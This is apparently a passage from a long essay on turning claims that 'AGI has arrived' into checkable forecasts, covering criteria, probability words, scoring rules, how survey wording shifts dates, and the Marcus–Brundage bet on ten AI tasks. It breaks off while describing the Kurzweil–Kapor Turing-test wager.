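Huang's "AGI has arrived" needs a definition before it can become a question. Since he gave none, suppose that AGI means AI that does most kinds of computer-based work as well as an experienced professional. This is close to OpenAI's charter but leaves out physical work. A first draft might look like this:

| Part | First draft |
|---|---|
| Event | GPT-6 Astra, as released on 3 September 2026, does 200 work tasks that professionals also do |
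| Threshold | On at least 120 tasks, two of three reviewers rate Astra's work as good as the professional's or better, without knowing which is which |
| Conditions of testing | Any software may connect Astra to the task, but no person may help during it |
| Source | A public report with all the tasks, the finished work and the ratings |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | Three people, named in advance, with no financial interest in AI |
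| Unclear cases | The judges replace faulty tasks; if no report appears by the deadline, the answer is "no" |

Practitioners would write twenty tasks for each of ten groups of occupations, such as accounting, design and customer service, and keep them secret until the test. Each task would take a professional between one and forty hours.

The threshold is 120 rather than 101 to make it unlikely that a system passes by luck. A system that can match professionals on exactly half of all such tasks would pass at least 101 out of 200 about 47% of the time, but at least 120 only about 0.3% of the time. The drawback is that a system that can match professionals on 55% of all such tasks will probably fail, even though 55% is more than half.

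The clairvoyant could answer this draft without asking for much clarification. But a clear question can still give a silly answer, so it is worth testing the draft on some imagined results.

Suppose that Astra passes 18 out of 20 tasks in each of seven groups, 126 in total, and none in the other three groups, which include customer service and project management. Under the draft, AGI would have arrived, but few people would call a system "general" if it failed every task in three of the ten groups. The draft needs a minimum for each group, say 7 tasks out of 20. That number is a matter of choice, and a sceptic may want 10.

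Now suppose that Astra passes 150 tasks, with at least 12 in every group, but a start-up has built a different software harness for each group, using checklists and templates by experienced accountants and designers. Each harness also had Astra do every task a hundred times and submitted the best version, at an average cost of $20,000 per task. No person helped *during* the task, so the answer is again "yes", even though much of the credit belongs to the experts who wrote the checklists and templates. Metaculus has its "unified" rule to prevent something similar. To fix the criterion, we can allow only one harness, which the testers must finalize before they see any tasks, and one submission per task, at a cost no higher than the professional's fee.

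Finally, if nobody runs the test, the answer under the draft is "no", so sceptics win without any evidence about Astra. The question should be void in that case, and its author should raise the money for the test before opening the question. If the tasks take ten hours on average and professionals charge $100 an hour, their work costs $200,000. Three reviewers who spend an hour on each task add $60,000. The testers should also start early, because OpenAI may withdraw Astra from sale once it has newer models.

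With these repairs, the question reads: "By 31 December 2027, will a public report show that GPT-6 Astra, as released on 3 September 2026, matched or beat an experienced professional on at least 120 of 200 unpublished computer-based tasks, including at least 7 of the 20 in each occupational group? Astra matches or beats the professional on a task if at least two of three blinded reviewers rate its work as good as the professional's or better. Astra must use one harness, fixed in advance, and make one submission per task, without human help and for no more than the professional's fee. Three judges, named in advance, replace faulty tasks and declare the result. If nobody runs the test in time, the question is void."

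This claim is much longer than "AGI has arrived", and it still has a proxy gap. No task lasts more than forty hours, so the test can't show whether Astra could learn a job over a year, as a new employee does. If Huang objected to that, to the threshold, or to the reviewers, he would have to say which line he wants to change, and we would learn more from his answer about what he meant than we did from his announcement.

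## Adding a date and a probability

Two people can agree on the wording of the question about Astra and both answer "yes", although one thinks "yes" is only slightly more likely than "no" and the other is almost sure. If the answer turns out to be "no", the second person has made the bigger mistake, but a listener can tell only if both said beforehand how likely they thought "yes" was.

### Words for likelihood

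Most people state their confidence in words, and others read those words very differently. In March 1951, an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was on the board that approved the report, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the other board members what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

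Kent drew up a chart that assigned probabilities to five expressions: 93% for "almost certain", 75% for "probable", 50% for "chances about even", 30% for "probably not" and 7% for "almost certainly not". He wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for events whose odds they could not estimate. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the numbers gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up hope of printing the chart in every report.

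Probability phrases often give readers only a rough sense of the odds. The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* lists the odds that analysts and policy staff attached to common phrases. For "serious possibility", the most frequent answer was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy staff, but only about half of each group came within ten points of it. Answers varied less for "highly likely", with about 80% of each group within ten points of the most frequent answer.

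AI companies use such phrases too. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and said these would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. The CIA's analysts most often took "expect" to mean 80%, though more than a third of them chose a figure over ten points away from that. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks what probability the company had in mind, since "we expect" sounds like more than 50%, and predicts that the forecast will be clearly false by the middle of 2027. If it is, outsiders won't know whether Anthropic meant 55% and made a small mistake, or meant 95% and made a large one.

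Writers also combine hedges. Kent calculates that if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, "we believe it likely" should mean about 56%, though hardly any writer intends that. Altman combined two hedges when he wrote that "we believe we may see" AI agents join the workforce. On Kent's chart, "we believe" means "probably" and "may" means only that something is neither certain nor impossible. Read that way, Altman's sentence means that agents joining the workforce is probably neither certain nor impossible.

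The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, made the best-known case for stating probabilities as numbers in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner. Someone who says there is a "fair chance" of an event can claim to have been right whatever happens. If forecasters give a number instead, other people can keep score, and the forecasters can learn from the results.

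The difference between 60% and 65% can be informative, but only if it comes from a skilled forecaster. When Tetlock's colleagues rounded the best forecasters' numbers from his tournaments to the nearest 5%, the forecasts became less accurate, whereas ordinary forecasters lost little accuracy even from much coarser rounding. The usual objection to giving a probability is that a number looks more exact than the knowledge behind it. Kent partly agreed, and he cut his first chart from eleven grades to five because the evidence could not justify such fine distinctions.

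### One outcome and many

If an event forecast as "70% likely" doesn't happen, the forecaster can truthfully reply that such events should fail to happen three times in ten. Popper saw that this was awkward for his theory, because no run of results, however lopsided, strictly contradicts a statement of probability. He answered that scientists must adopt a rule for treating very improbable results as refutations.

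For such a rule to be of use, there have to be many forecasts. Suppose that someone makes 20 separate forecasts and gives each a 90% chance. A forecaster shows good *calibration* if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 18 of these 20 should come true. The chance of exactly *k* misses is

C(20, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* forecasts miss. Adding this up for six or more misses gives 1.1%. If only 14 or fewer come true, a listener can go on believing that the forecaster is calibrated, but also has to believe in a piece of bad luck that happens about once in 90 times. Overconfidence is a better explanation. Someone who says "90%" about events that really have a 70% chance is about 22 times as likely to get exactly 14 right as someone who is calibrated.

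This calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent, and forecasts about AI often aren't. If all 20 assume that models will keep improving at the present rate, a slowdown will make most of them wrong together, and a listener will learn little more from the 20 than from one. The listener also has to avoid searching through many forecasters for one with a bad record, because among 100 perfectly calibrated forecasters, about one should do this badly by chance.

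Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If half the events on a list happen, someone who gave each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely. A useful forecaster also gives high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to those that don't.

AGI will arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can build a track record of predicting it. A listener can still check the forecaster's record on other questions. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and described forecasting skill as a stable trait, because highly accurate forecasters tend to stay that way. This skill may not carry over to AI, though. According to Todd, the forecasters with the best geopolitical records underestimated recent AI progress the most.

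### Scoring a single forecast

A *scoring rule* grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The *logarithmic score* depends on the probability *q* that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln *q*

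Both are penalties, so lower is better. (Some versions double the Brier score or reverse the sign of the logarithmic one.)

In 2024, the AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin made a forecast that is easy to grade. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he thought it "likely (p=.6)" that one of OpenAI's o-series models, such as o3, would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. No o-series model solved one that year, so McLaughlin's Brier score is 0.6² = 0.36 and his logarithmic score is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. He did somewhat worse than someone with no opinion, who would have said 50% and scored 0.25 and 0.69. A forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0025 and 0.05.

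The number was worth adding. The CIA's analysts most often took "likely" to mean 70%, and a listener who did the same would have given McLaughlin a Brier score of 0.49.

| Stated probability | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
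| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | unlimited |

Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If you believe that an event has probability *b* but announce *p*, you should expect a Brier score of *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*². This equals (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*), which is smallest when *p* = *b*. If the penalty were the distance between *p* and the outcome, without the squaring, forecasters could do better by exaggerating. Someone who believed 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for announcing 60% and 0.40 for announcing 100%.

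McLaughlin's score depended heavily on the deadline. In September 2026, about eight months after it passed, OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven. If he had left out "in 2025", people might now praise his foresight, or argue about whether the unreleased model that found the proof belonged to the o-series. Because he gave a year, anyone could tell on 1 January 2026 that he was wrong.

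But a single deadline treats a near miss like any other miss. McLaughlin would have had the same score if AI had needed until 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 AI researchers estimated that AI would take another 27 years to solve long-standing problems of this kind. That estimate was off by more than two decades.

The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had a later deadline. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, which earns a Brier score of 0.16. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel disagreed widely, with a quarter of the experts at about 81% or above and another quarter at about 30% or below. An expert at 81% scores 0.04, and one at 30% scores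 0.49.

These experts gave the same probability as McLaughlin, 60%, and did better only because their forecast allowed fifteen more years. A fair comparison would require the probability each gave for the same date. Forecasters can make this possible by giving probabilities for several dates, such as 2025, 2030 and 2040.

### Claims of certainty

*2025 in AI predictions* also quotes someone who saw "zero chance we won't reach AGI" by the end of 2026. He defined AGI as AI capable of doing all jobs, so he gave both a definition and a date, which most company leaders don't. With less than a month left, he looks certain to be wrong, because no AI can do every job from surgery to plumbing.

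"Zero chance we won't" means a probability of 100%. If AGI doesn't arrive in time, the Brier score will be 1, the worst possible. The logarithmic score for a missed forecast grows without limit as the stated probability approaches 100%. It is 4.6 for someone who said 99%, 6.9 for 99.9% and 9.2 for 99.99%. Someone who said 100% gets an infinite score, so their average stays infinite however many of their later forecasts come true.

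That follows from what certainty means, though it may seem excessive. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds, so no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Someone who gives zero probability to a world without AGI in 2027 would have to conclude, if they saw no sign of AGI that year, that it had arrived unnoticed. They should also be willing to bet their house against a penny that AGI will exist in 2027. Hardly anyone who says "zero chance" means this, so they could say "1%" instead and lose almost nothing if they turned out to be right.

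Sceptics run the same risk, as does Huang, who put the odds that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia at zero.

The choice between the two rules matters most for rare disasters. Suppose that one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe next year at 1% and another at 0.01%. If the catastrophe happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.9998, which are nearly equal, though the second person thought it a hundred times less likely. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. (If nothing happens, both rules give both people a score close to zero, and it would take a great many years to tell them apart.)

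### Which outcomes tell two views apart

A score shows how well one person predicted. To decide between two people's views, a listener needs a *discriminating prediction*, an observation to which the two people assign clearly different probabilities. The *likelihood ratio* measures this difference by dividing the probability one person assigned to what happened by the probability the other assigned to it.

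Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, gives a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. By AGI he means AI that can replace the human, for less money, in "the power-weighted majority of human jobs". Imagine a rival who accepts this definition but gives only 20%. If AGI arrives in time, the likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.20 = 3.75 in Critch's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.80/0.25 = 3.2 in the rival's favour. The listener multiplies the odds on Critch's view by 3.75 in the first case and divides them by 3.2 in the second:

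| Listener's trust in Critch's view today | If AGI arrives by the end of 2028 | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 3% |
| 50% | 79% | 24% |
| 90% | 97% | 74% |

Either outcome should change an undecided listener's view substantially, but it won't settle the matter. Someone who strongly trusts Critch's view today can reasonably still lean towards it in 2029 if AGI hasn't arrived, though with less confidence. A listener whose view doesn't change at all is treating the 75% forecast as if it fit both outcomes equally well.

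All this works only if a judge can apply the definition. "Power-weighted" presumably means that a chief executive's job counts for more than a cashier's, but Critch and the rival would have to agree on how much more. If they left that until 2029, each could choose weights that suited him.

Some predictions distinguish well between two views only if they turn out one way. If one view gives an event a 99% chance and the other gives it 80%, seeing the event happen favours the first view by only 1.24 to 1, while seeing it not happen favours the second by 20 to 1. An enthusiast therefore gains little credit when a new model beats last year's on a benchmark, because nearly everybody expected it to. A year without any such improvement would be much more informative.

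A test can easily fail to distinguish between opposing views about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted the year's developments about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance. Many of the questions were about benchmark scores, and people can agree about next year's scores while disagreeing about how much high scores will change the world. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree in this way, so better results on the same benchmarks would do little to settle their argument.

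Critch's forecast can't be checked for another two years. Meanwhile, he and his rival could look for earlier events they disagree about, even mildly. An event with a likelihood ratio of 2 is weak evidence by itself, but five independent ones that all favoured the same person would multiply the odds that the person is right by 32. They could also bet on these events, because any odds between their two probabilities look favourable to both.

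### Dates that keep moving

If someone announces every January that AGI is five years away, no forecast ever fails, because a new one replaces it four years before its deadline.

Such a person could be both honest and consistent. A radioactive atom with a half-life of five years always has an even chance of lasting another five, however long it has lasted. Someone could think AGI's arrival works the same way, perhaps because it requires a discovery that might come at any time. An even chance within five years then means about a 13% chance each year.

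Stating that yearly chance makes the view testable. It implies a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived after five years, 75% after ten and 94% after twenty. The forecaster therefore gives only a 6% chance to twenty years passing without AGI. A rival who says 2% a year gives that outcome 67%, so if it happens, the likelihood ratio will favour the rival by almost 11 to 1. "Five years away" gave only the median and left out the probabilities for other years. The full distribution gives a forecast for each year, and people can grade each one as it comes due.

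The distribution also makes it simple to check revisions, by following the probability for a fixed year instead of the median date. In January 2025, the forecaster in this example gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the start of 2030. If it hasn't arrived a year later, the chance for the same date should fall to 43%. A forecaster who still says "50% by 2030" in 2026 has therefore changed their mind and should explain why.

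*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) states that people who reason by Bayes' rule shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds. Someone who always lowers their probability of AGI by 2040 should have started with a lower one. This principle applies to probabilities, not to median dates. The dates in the collection have moved in both directions. Benjamin Todd was the only named forecaster who moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

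AGI forecasts as a whole haven't been rolling either. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) notes that the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025. The predicted wait shrank from 33 years to eight, whereas a rolling date would have stayed 33 years away.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, plans to revise its forecasts every quarter and explains its changes in some detail. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reason for the change was that Kokotajlo now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

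In August Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought this milestone forward too, saying in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it will likely arrive in 2027. They were responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

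This is a bold forecast and its date is near, but it has two weak points. The milestone depends on whether a company would rather lose all its human researchers or all its AI, and no company is likely to face that choice openly. The forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the group should define what would count as one before it happens.

### How the wording of a survey moves the date

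When news reports say that experts expect AGI by a certain year, the year depends partly on how the experts were asked. The clearest evidence comes from a survey by Grace and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research organisation AI Impacts. In autumn 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The group asked about tasks gave 2047 as the date when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, while the group asked about occupations gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Aguilera Briones cites both dates.

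Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. They don't know why, but they offer several possible reasons. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may have thought of physical work only if they were asked about occupations. Some may also have estimated when employers would *adopt* the machines, although both questions were only about feasibility.

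A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half of the people by which year a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. They asked the other half how likely it was within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first question and 34 with the second. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the published date of 2047 gives them equal weight. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* later recommended also combining the answers about tasks and occupations, and showing how widely individuals differed. Although an average of two questions doesn't answer either one, combining the answers is more honest than choosing the date one prefers.

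Definitions also change as people pass the results on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the milestone behind the earlier date as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. The survey asked about a much stronger milestone, in which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, made a similar mistake in 2025 when it reported that the average expert in its survey saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would *choose* "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened.

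The two answers can differ a lot. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expert's best forecast of the share voting "rapid" is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The institute corrected its report. It had good reason to ask about the panel's vote, because somebody can count votes in 2030 and grade the forecasts, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. titotal suggests asking both questions, one to learn what experts believe and the other to score them. At least one panel member admitted misreading the original question, so nobody can be sure what the 23% means.

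The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of AGI itself, made in April and May 2026. The question was whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and if so, when. AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. *Assuming that it did*, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with top results in earlier forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

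The assumption that AGI will come at all is easy to overlook. An 80% chance of AGI this century, multiplied by a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, gives a 40% chance by 2050. By the same rough calculation, the chance is 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% in about 2057. A headline that gave 2050 as the year by which experts see a 50% chance of AGI would be about seven years too early.

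| Who answered, and when | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Every task | 2061 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Non-physical occupations | 2047, if before 2100 |

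The 2023 and 2026 forecasts in this table come from different people and concern different milestones, so they don't show that experts became more pessimistic. The 2026 milestone is easier in some ways, since it leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person. It is harder in other ways, because the system must be on sale, beat very good professionals and convince most of the panel.

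Finding out whether opinions have changed requires asking the same people the same question again. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with a scale of technological importance, on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panel members estimated how high AI would rank by 2040. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, but they can't be due to a change in the question's wording.

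## Deciding whether a claim has come true

People can still dispute the outcome of a forecast that has clear criteria, a deadline and a probability, because someone has to judge whether the evidence meets the criteria. The people who write the forecast can give that judge detailed rules or leave room for discretion. They also choose the judge, and one who gains from a particular answer can make the result unreliable even when the claim is well written.

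### Rules, discretion and interested judges

"Do not drive faster than 50 km/h" is a rule, while "do not drive dangerously" leaves the decision to a court. Drivers can tell from the dashboard whether they are obeying the rule. But the rule penalises a careful driver who does 55 on an empty road at noon, and permits a reckless one to do 49 in thick fog. A court could judge both drivers correctly, but nobody can be sure beforehand what it will decide.

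Financial firms have learned to prefer rules when a lot of money depends on the answer. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster strikes. Some early bonds had unclear terms, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bonds covered. Newer bonds tend to be tied to something easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. But a storm can flatten a town and miss the gauge, which is another case of the proxy gap.

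When a company buys the maker of an experimental drug, it often agrees to pay more if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date. Anyone can check whether the drug was approved, yet the decision rests on long expert judgement by people who work for neither company. AGI has no such agency, so bettors and companies have to find their own judges.

A judge's interests matter more when the judge has more discretion. A bond investor who would lose money in a storm can't plausibly dispute a wind gauge reading, but could argue for years about whether the storm was "severe". If a company decides whether it has built AGI, and gains by saying yes, then "we will have AGI by 2028" is little more than a prediction that the company will say so by then.

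OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" at that point, according to The Decoder. They will therefore judge their own forecast, using a definition they write after seeing what they have built.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The best-known bet on AGI relies heavily on discretion. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms of a wager on ten tasks. Gary Marcus had criticised generative AI for years. Miles Brundage had left OpenAI two months earlier, after six years there, and expected rapid progress. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027:

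1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it, including ones that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
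5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, again with little or no human help.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, on the same condition.
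10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage describe four of the ten tasks as ones you might expect ordinary adults to do, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. Brundage needs AI to do eight tasks to win, so it must do at least two of the hardest four. One reader commented that Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel standards went well beyond what he would expect of AGI, and that the bet probably favored Marcus. Marcus and Brundage call eight out of ten "strong evidence" of generality, which leaves open that an AI could score six and still be general.

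The tasks came from two lists Marcus published in 2023 and 2024. The two men dropped the physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the result would not depend on robots. They ruled out using ten completely separate systems but allowed some tailoring to each task, reasoning that people don't write screenplays without having seen a film.

They also counted a task if AI could do it at modest cost, even if nobody had actually done it. They set the limit at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. This avoids the problem with Metaculus's weak AGI question, where nobody has much reason to run the tests. But no website will publish whether a task could have been done within those limits, so a person has to decide.

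A panel of judges will decide whether the claim has come true, and the terms give it broad discretion. The judges may consult whomever they like and take months to decide. Marcus and Brundage will choose them by mutual agreement. The published terms don't include the judges' names, how many there will be, or a procedure to follow if the two can't agree.

The word "calibre" lets the claim's judges decide whether an AI-written book is good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, even if it doesn't win one. "An AI-written book wins a Pulitzer Prize" would have been far easier to check, but a prize jury might refuse to consider such a book, or might give the prize to an author who had hidden the AI's role. Asking whether the book is good enough avoids both problems, but makes the result depend on the judges' taste in books.

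Since publication, the two men have amended the terms to specify that biographies and obituaries must match New York Times obituaries in length and quality. They called this a clarification, but it seems to make the test harder, since few ordinary adults could write such an obituary.

The amendment makes the mathematical task easier. The task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs. A proof in a new paper may rely on hundreds of pages of earlier results, and if nobody has translated those into a form a computer can check, formalising the paper means formalising them too. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had framed the challenge, Marcus and Brundage replaced the task with a test on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The proofs may use only theorems and definitions that existing formal libraries contain, or that one can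 reach by reading at most *N* more pages. The AI has to succeed on all 20 papers.

This is much closer to a rule, although the terms still give *N* as "TBA" and let the judges make the final decision. It is also stricter than it looks, because a system that could handle 97% of such papers would get all 20 right only about 54% of the time.

### What the stakes show about Brundage's confidence

If AI can do eight of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Suppose that Brundage cares about these sums as he would about winnings and losses, and that *p* is his probability of winning. He breaks even when

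*p* × $2,000 = (1 − *p*) × $20,000

so *p* = 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Taken at face value, the bet shows that Brundage thought he had at least a 91% chance.

Other forecasters were far less confident. Early on, 54 people forecasting on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, his expected loss was about $16,000. On the same page, forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and answer questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance for the task about proofs. They doubted that AI could do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, but thought it would very likely do some of them before 2030.

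We can infer much less about Marcus from the stakes. The bet was worth taking if he thought he had more than a 9% chance of winning, so he could have been almost sure that he would win or almost sure that he would lose. Some readers evidently took the lopsided stakes as a sign that he had doubts, because the two men later added a note explaining that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and don't indicate a lack of confidence on Marcus's part.

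A pledge in the small print also weakens the inference about Brundage. Both men promise to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so Brundage will give away $20,000 either way, and the result decides only whether he or Marcus picks the charities. If he thought Marcus's choice would do as much good as his own, losing would leave him no worse off, and he could sensibly have taken the bet however unlikely he thought he was to win.

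He presumably prefers his own choice of charity, and few people like to lose in public, so the bet is still a sign of confidence. But an outsider can't infer a probability such as 91% from it. It would have been simpler for each man to publish a probability, which anyone could grade afterwards with a scoring rule.

### Where the tasks stand

On the day Astra launched, Marcus (2026) proposed trying the new model on the ten tasks in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. He found Astra impressive, but expected it to do best where answers can be verified and to have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He also complained that enthusiasts had been able to try the model early and sceptics had not.

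Marcus's count of zero should be read with some caution, because he is a party to the bet and "succeeded" is a stricter standard than the one he agreed to. The bet requires only that AI could do a task at modest cost, and by December 2026 AI appears to have met that standard for a few of the tasks.

Translating proofs is the task that most clearly looks met. By OpenAI's account, Astra put the Navier–Stokes proof, which was new research on one of the most famous problems in mathematics, into a form that a computer could check. The judges would still want to see the test on 20 papers. Answering questions about a novel also looks met, since GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on the psychometric scale in 2025, and newer models have followed. Writing legal briefs is probably met too. The terms allow some tailoring, so engineers could attach a program that looks up every case the AI cites,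 and a few experienced lawyers could decide whether the result was persuasive.

Four tasks are arguable. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that it can learn unfamiliar games, and even its expensive runs cost a small fraction of $1 million. But those games are small turn-based puzzles, and the terms require "almost any new video game", which would include fast three-dimensional ones. Knowing when to laugh at a film takes more than following the dialogue, and GPT-5 scored much lower on sight and hearing than on reading. Newer models may well be good enough, but someone should test them on a film that came out after their training. Editors should judge whether AI can write an obituary to the standard of the New York Times, ideally without knowing which obituaries AI wrote.

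The fourth is programming, which is hard to judge because of the words "reliably" and "bug-free". METR's time horizons of up to 27 hours suggest that AI can write very large programs, but those figures are for a 50% success rate. Most professional programmers would also fail if "bug-free" were taken literally, so the judges will have to decide whether one obscure fault in 10,000 lines counts as failure.

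Scientific discovery is arguable for another reason. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem is an exceptional achievement, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and a judge might doubt that a proof about fluid equations shifts a paradigm. Another judge could reply that the word "calibre" was included so that the actual prize wouldn't be required. The model that found the proof is unreleased, but that shouldn't matter, because the terms require only that such a system exist.

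The conditions for books and screenplays seem unmet, since no AI-written novel or script has a reputation near the Pulitzer or Oscar level. Marcus expects AI to struggle with these open-ended tasks.

Brundage can miss two tasks and still win. If he misses the book and the screenplay, he needs all eight others, including bug-free code and a Nobel-calibre discovery. If those eight were independent, each would need a chance of almost 99% to give him an overall chance of 91%. They aren't independent, since a lenient panel would be lenient about several tasks at once. The result may therefore depend more on how three or four people interpret the word "paradigm" than on what AI can do in 2027.

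Marcus's proposal to try Astra on the tasks would help with this if he and Brundage chose the judges first. To give a practice verdict on Astra, a 2026 model, the judges would have to decide how to treat obscure bugs and mathematical discoveries before they knew which answer would decide the bet.

### Three wagers with tighter rules

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000, for charity, on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil thinks one will. Their rules are unusually detailed. Three judges each interview four candidates, a computer and three people, by typing. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that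 of at least two of the three people. All candidates may invent a life history.

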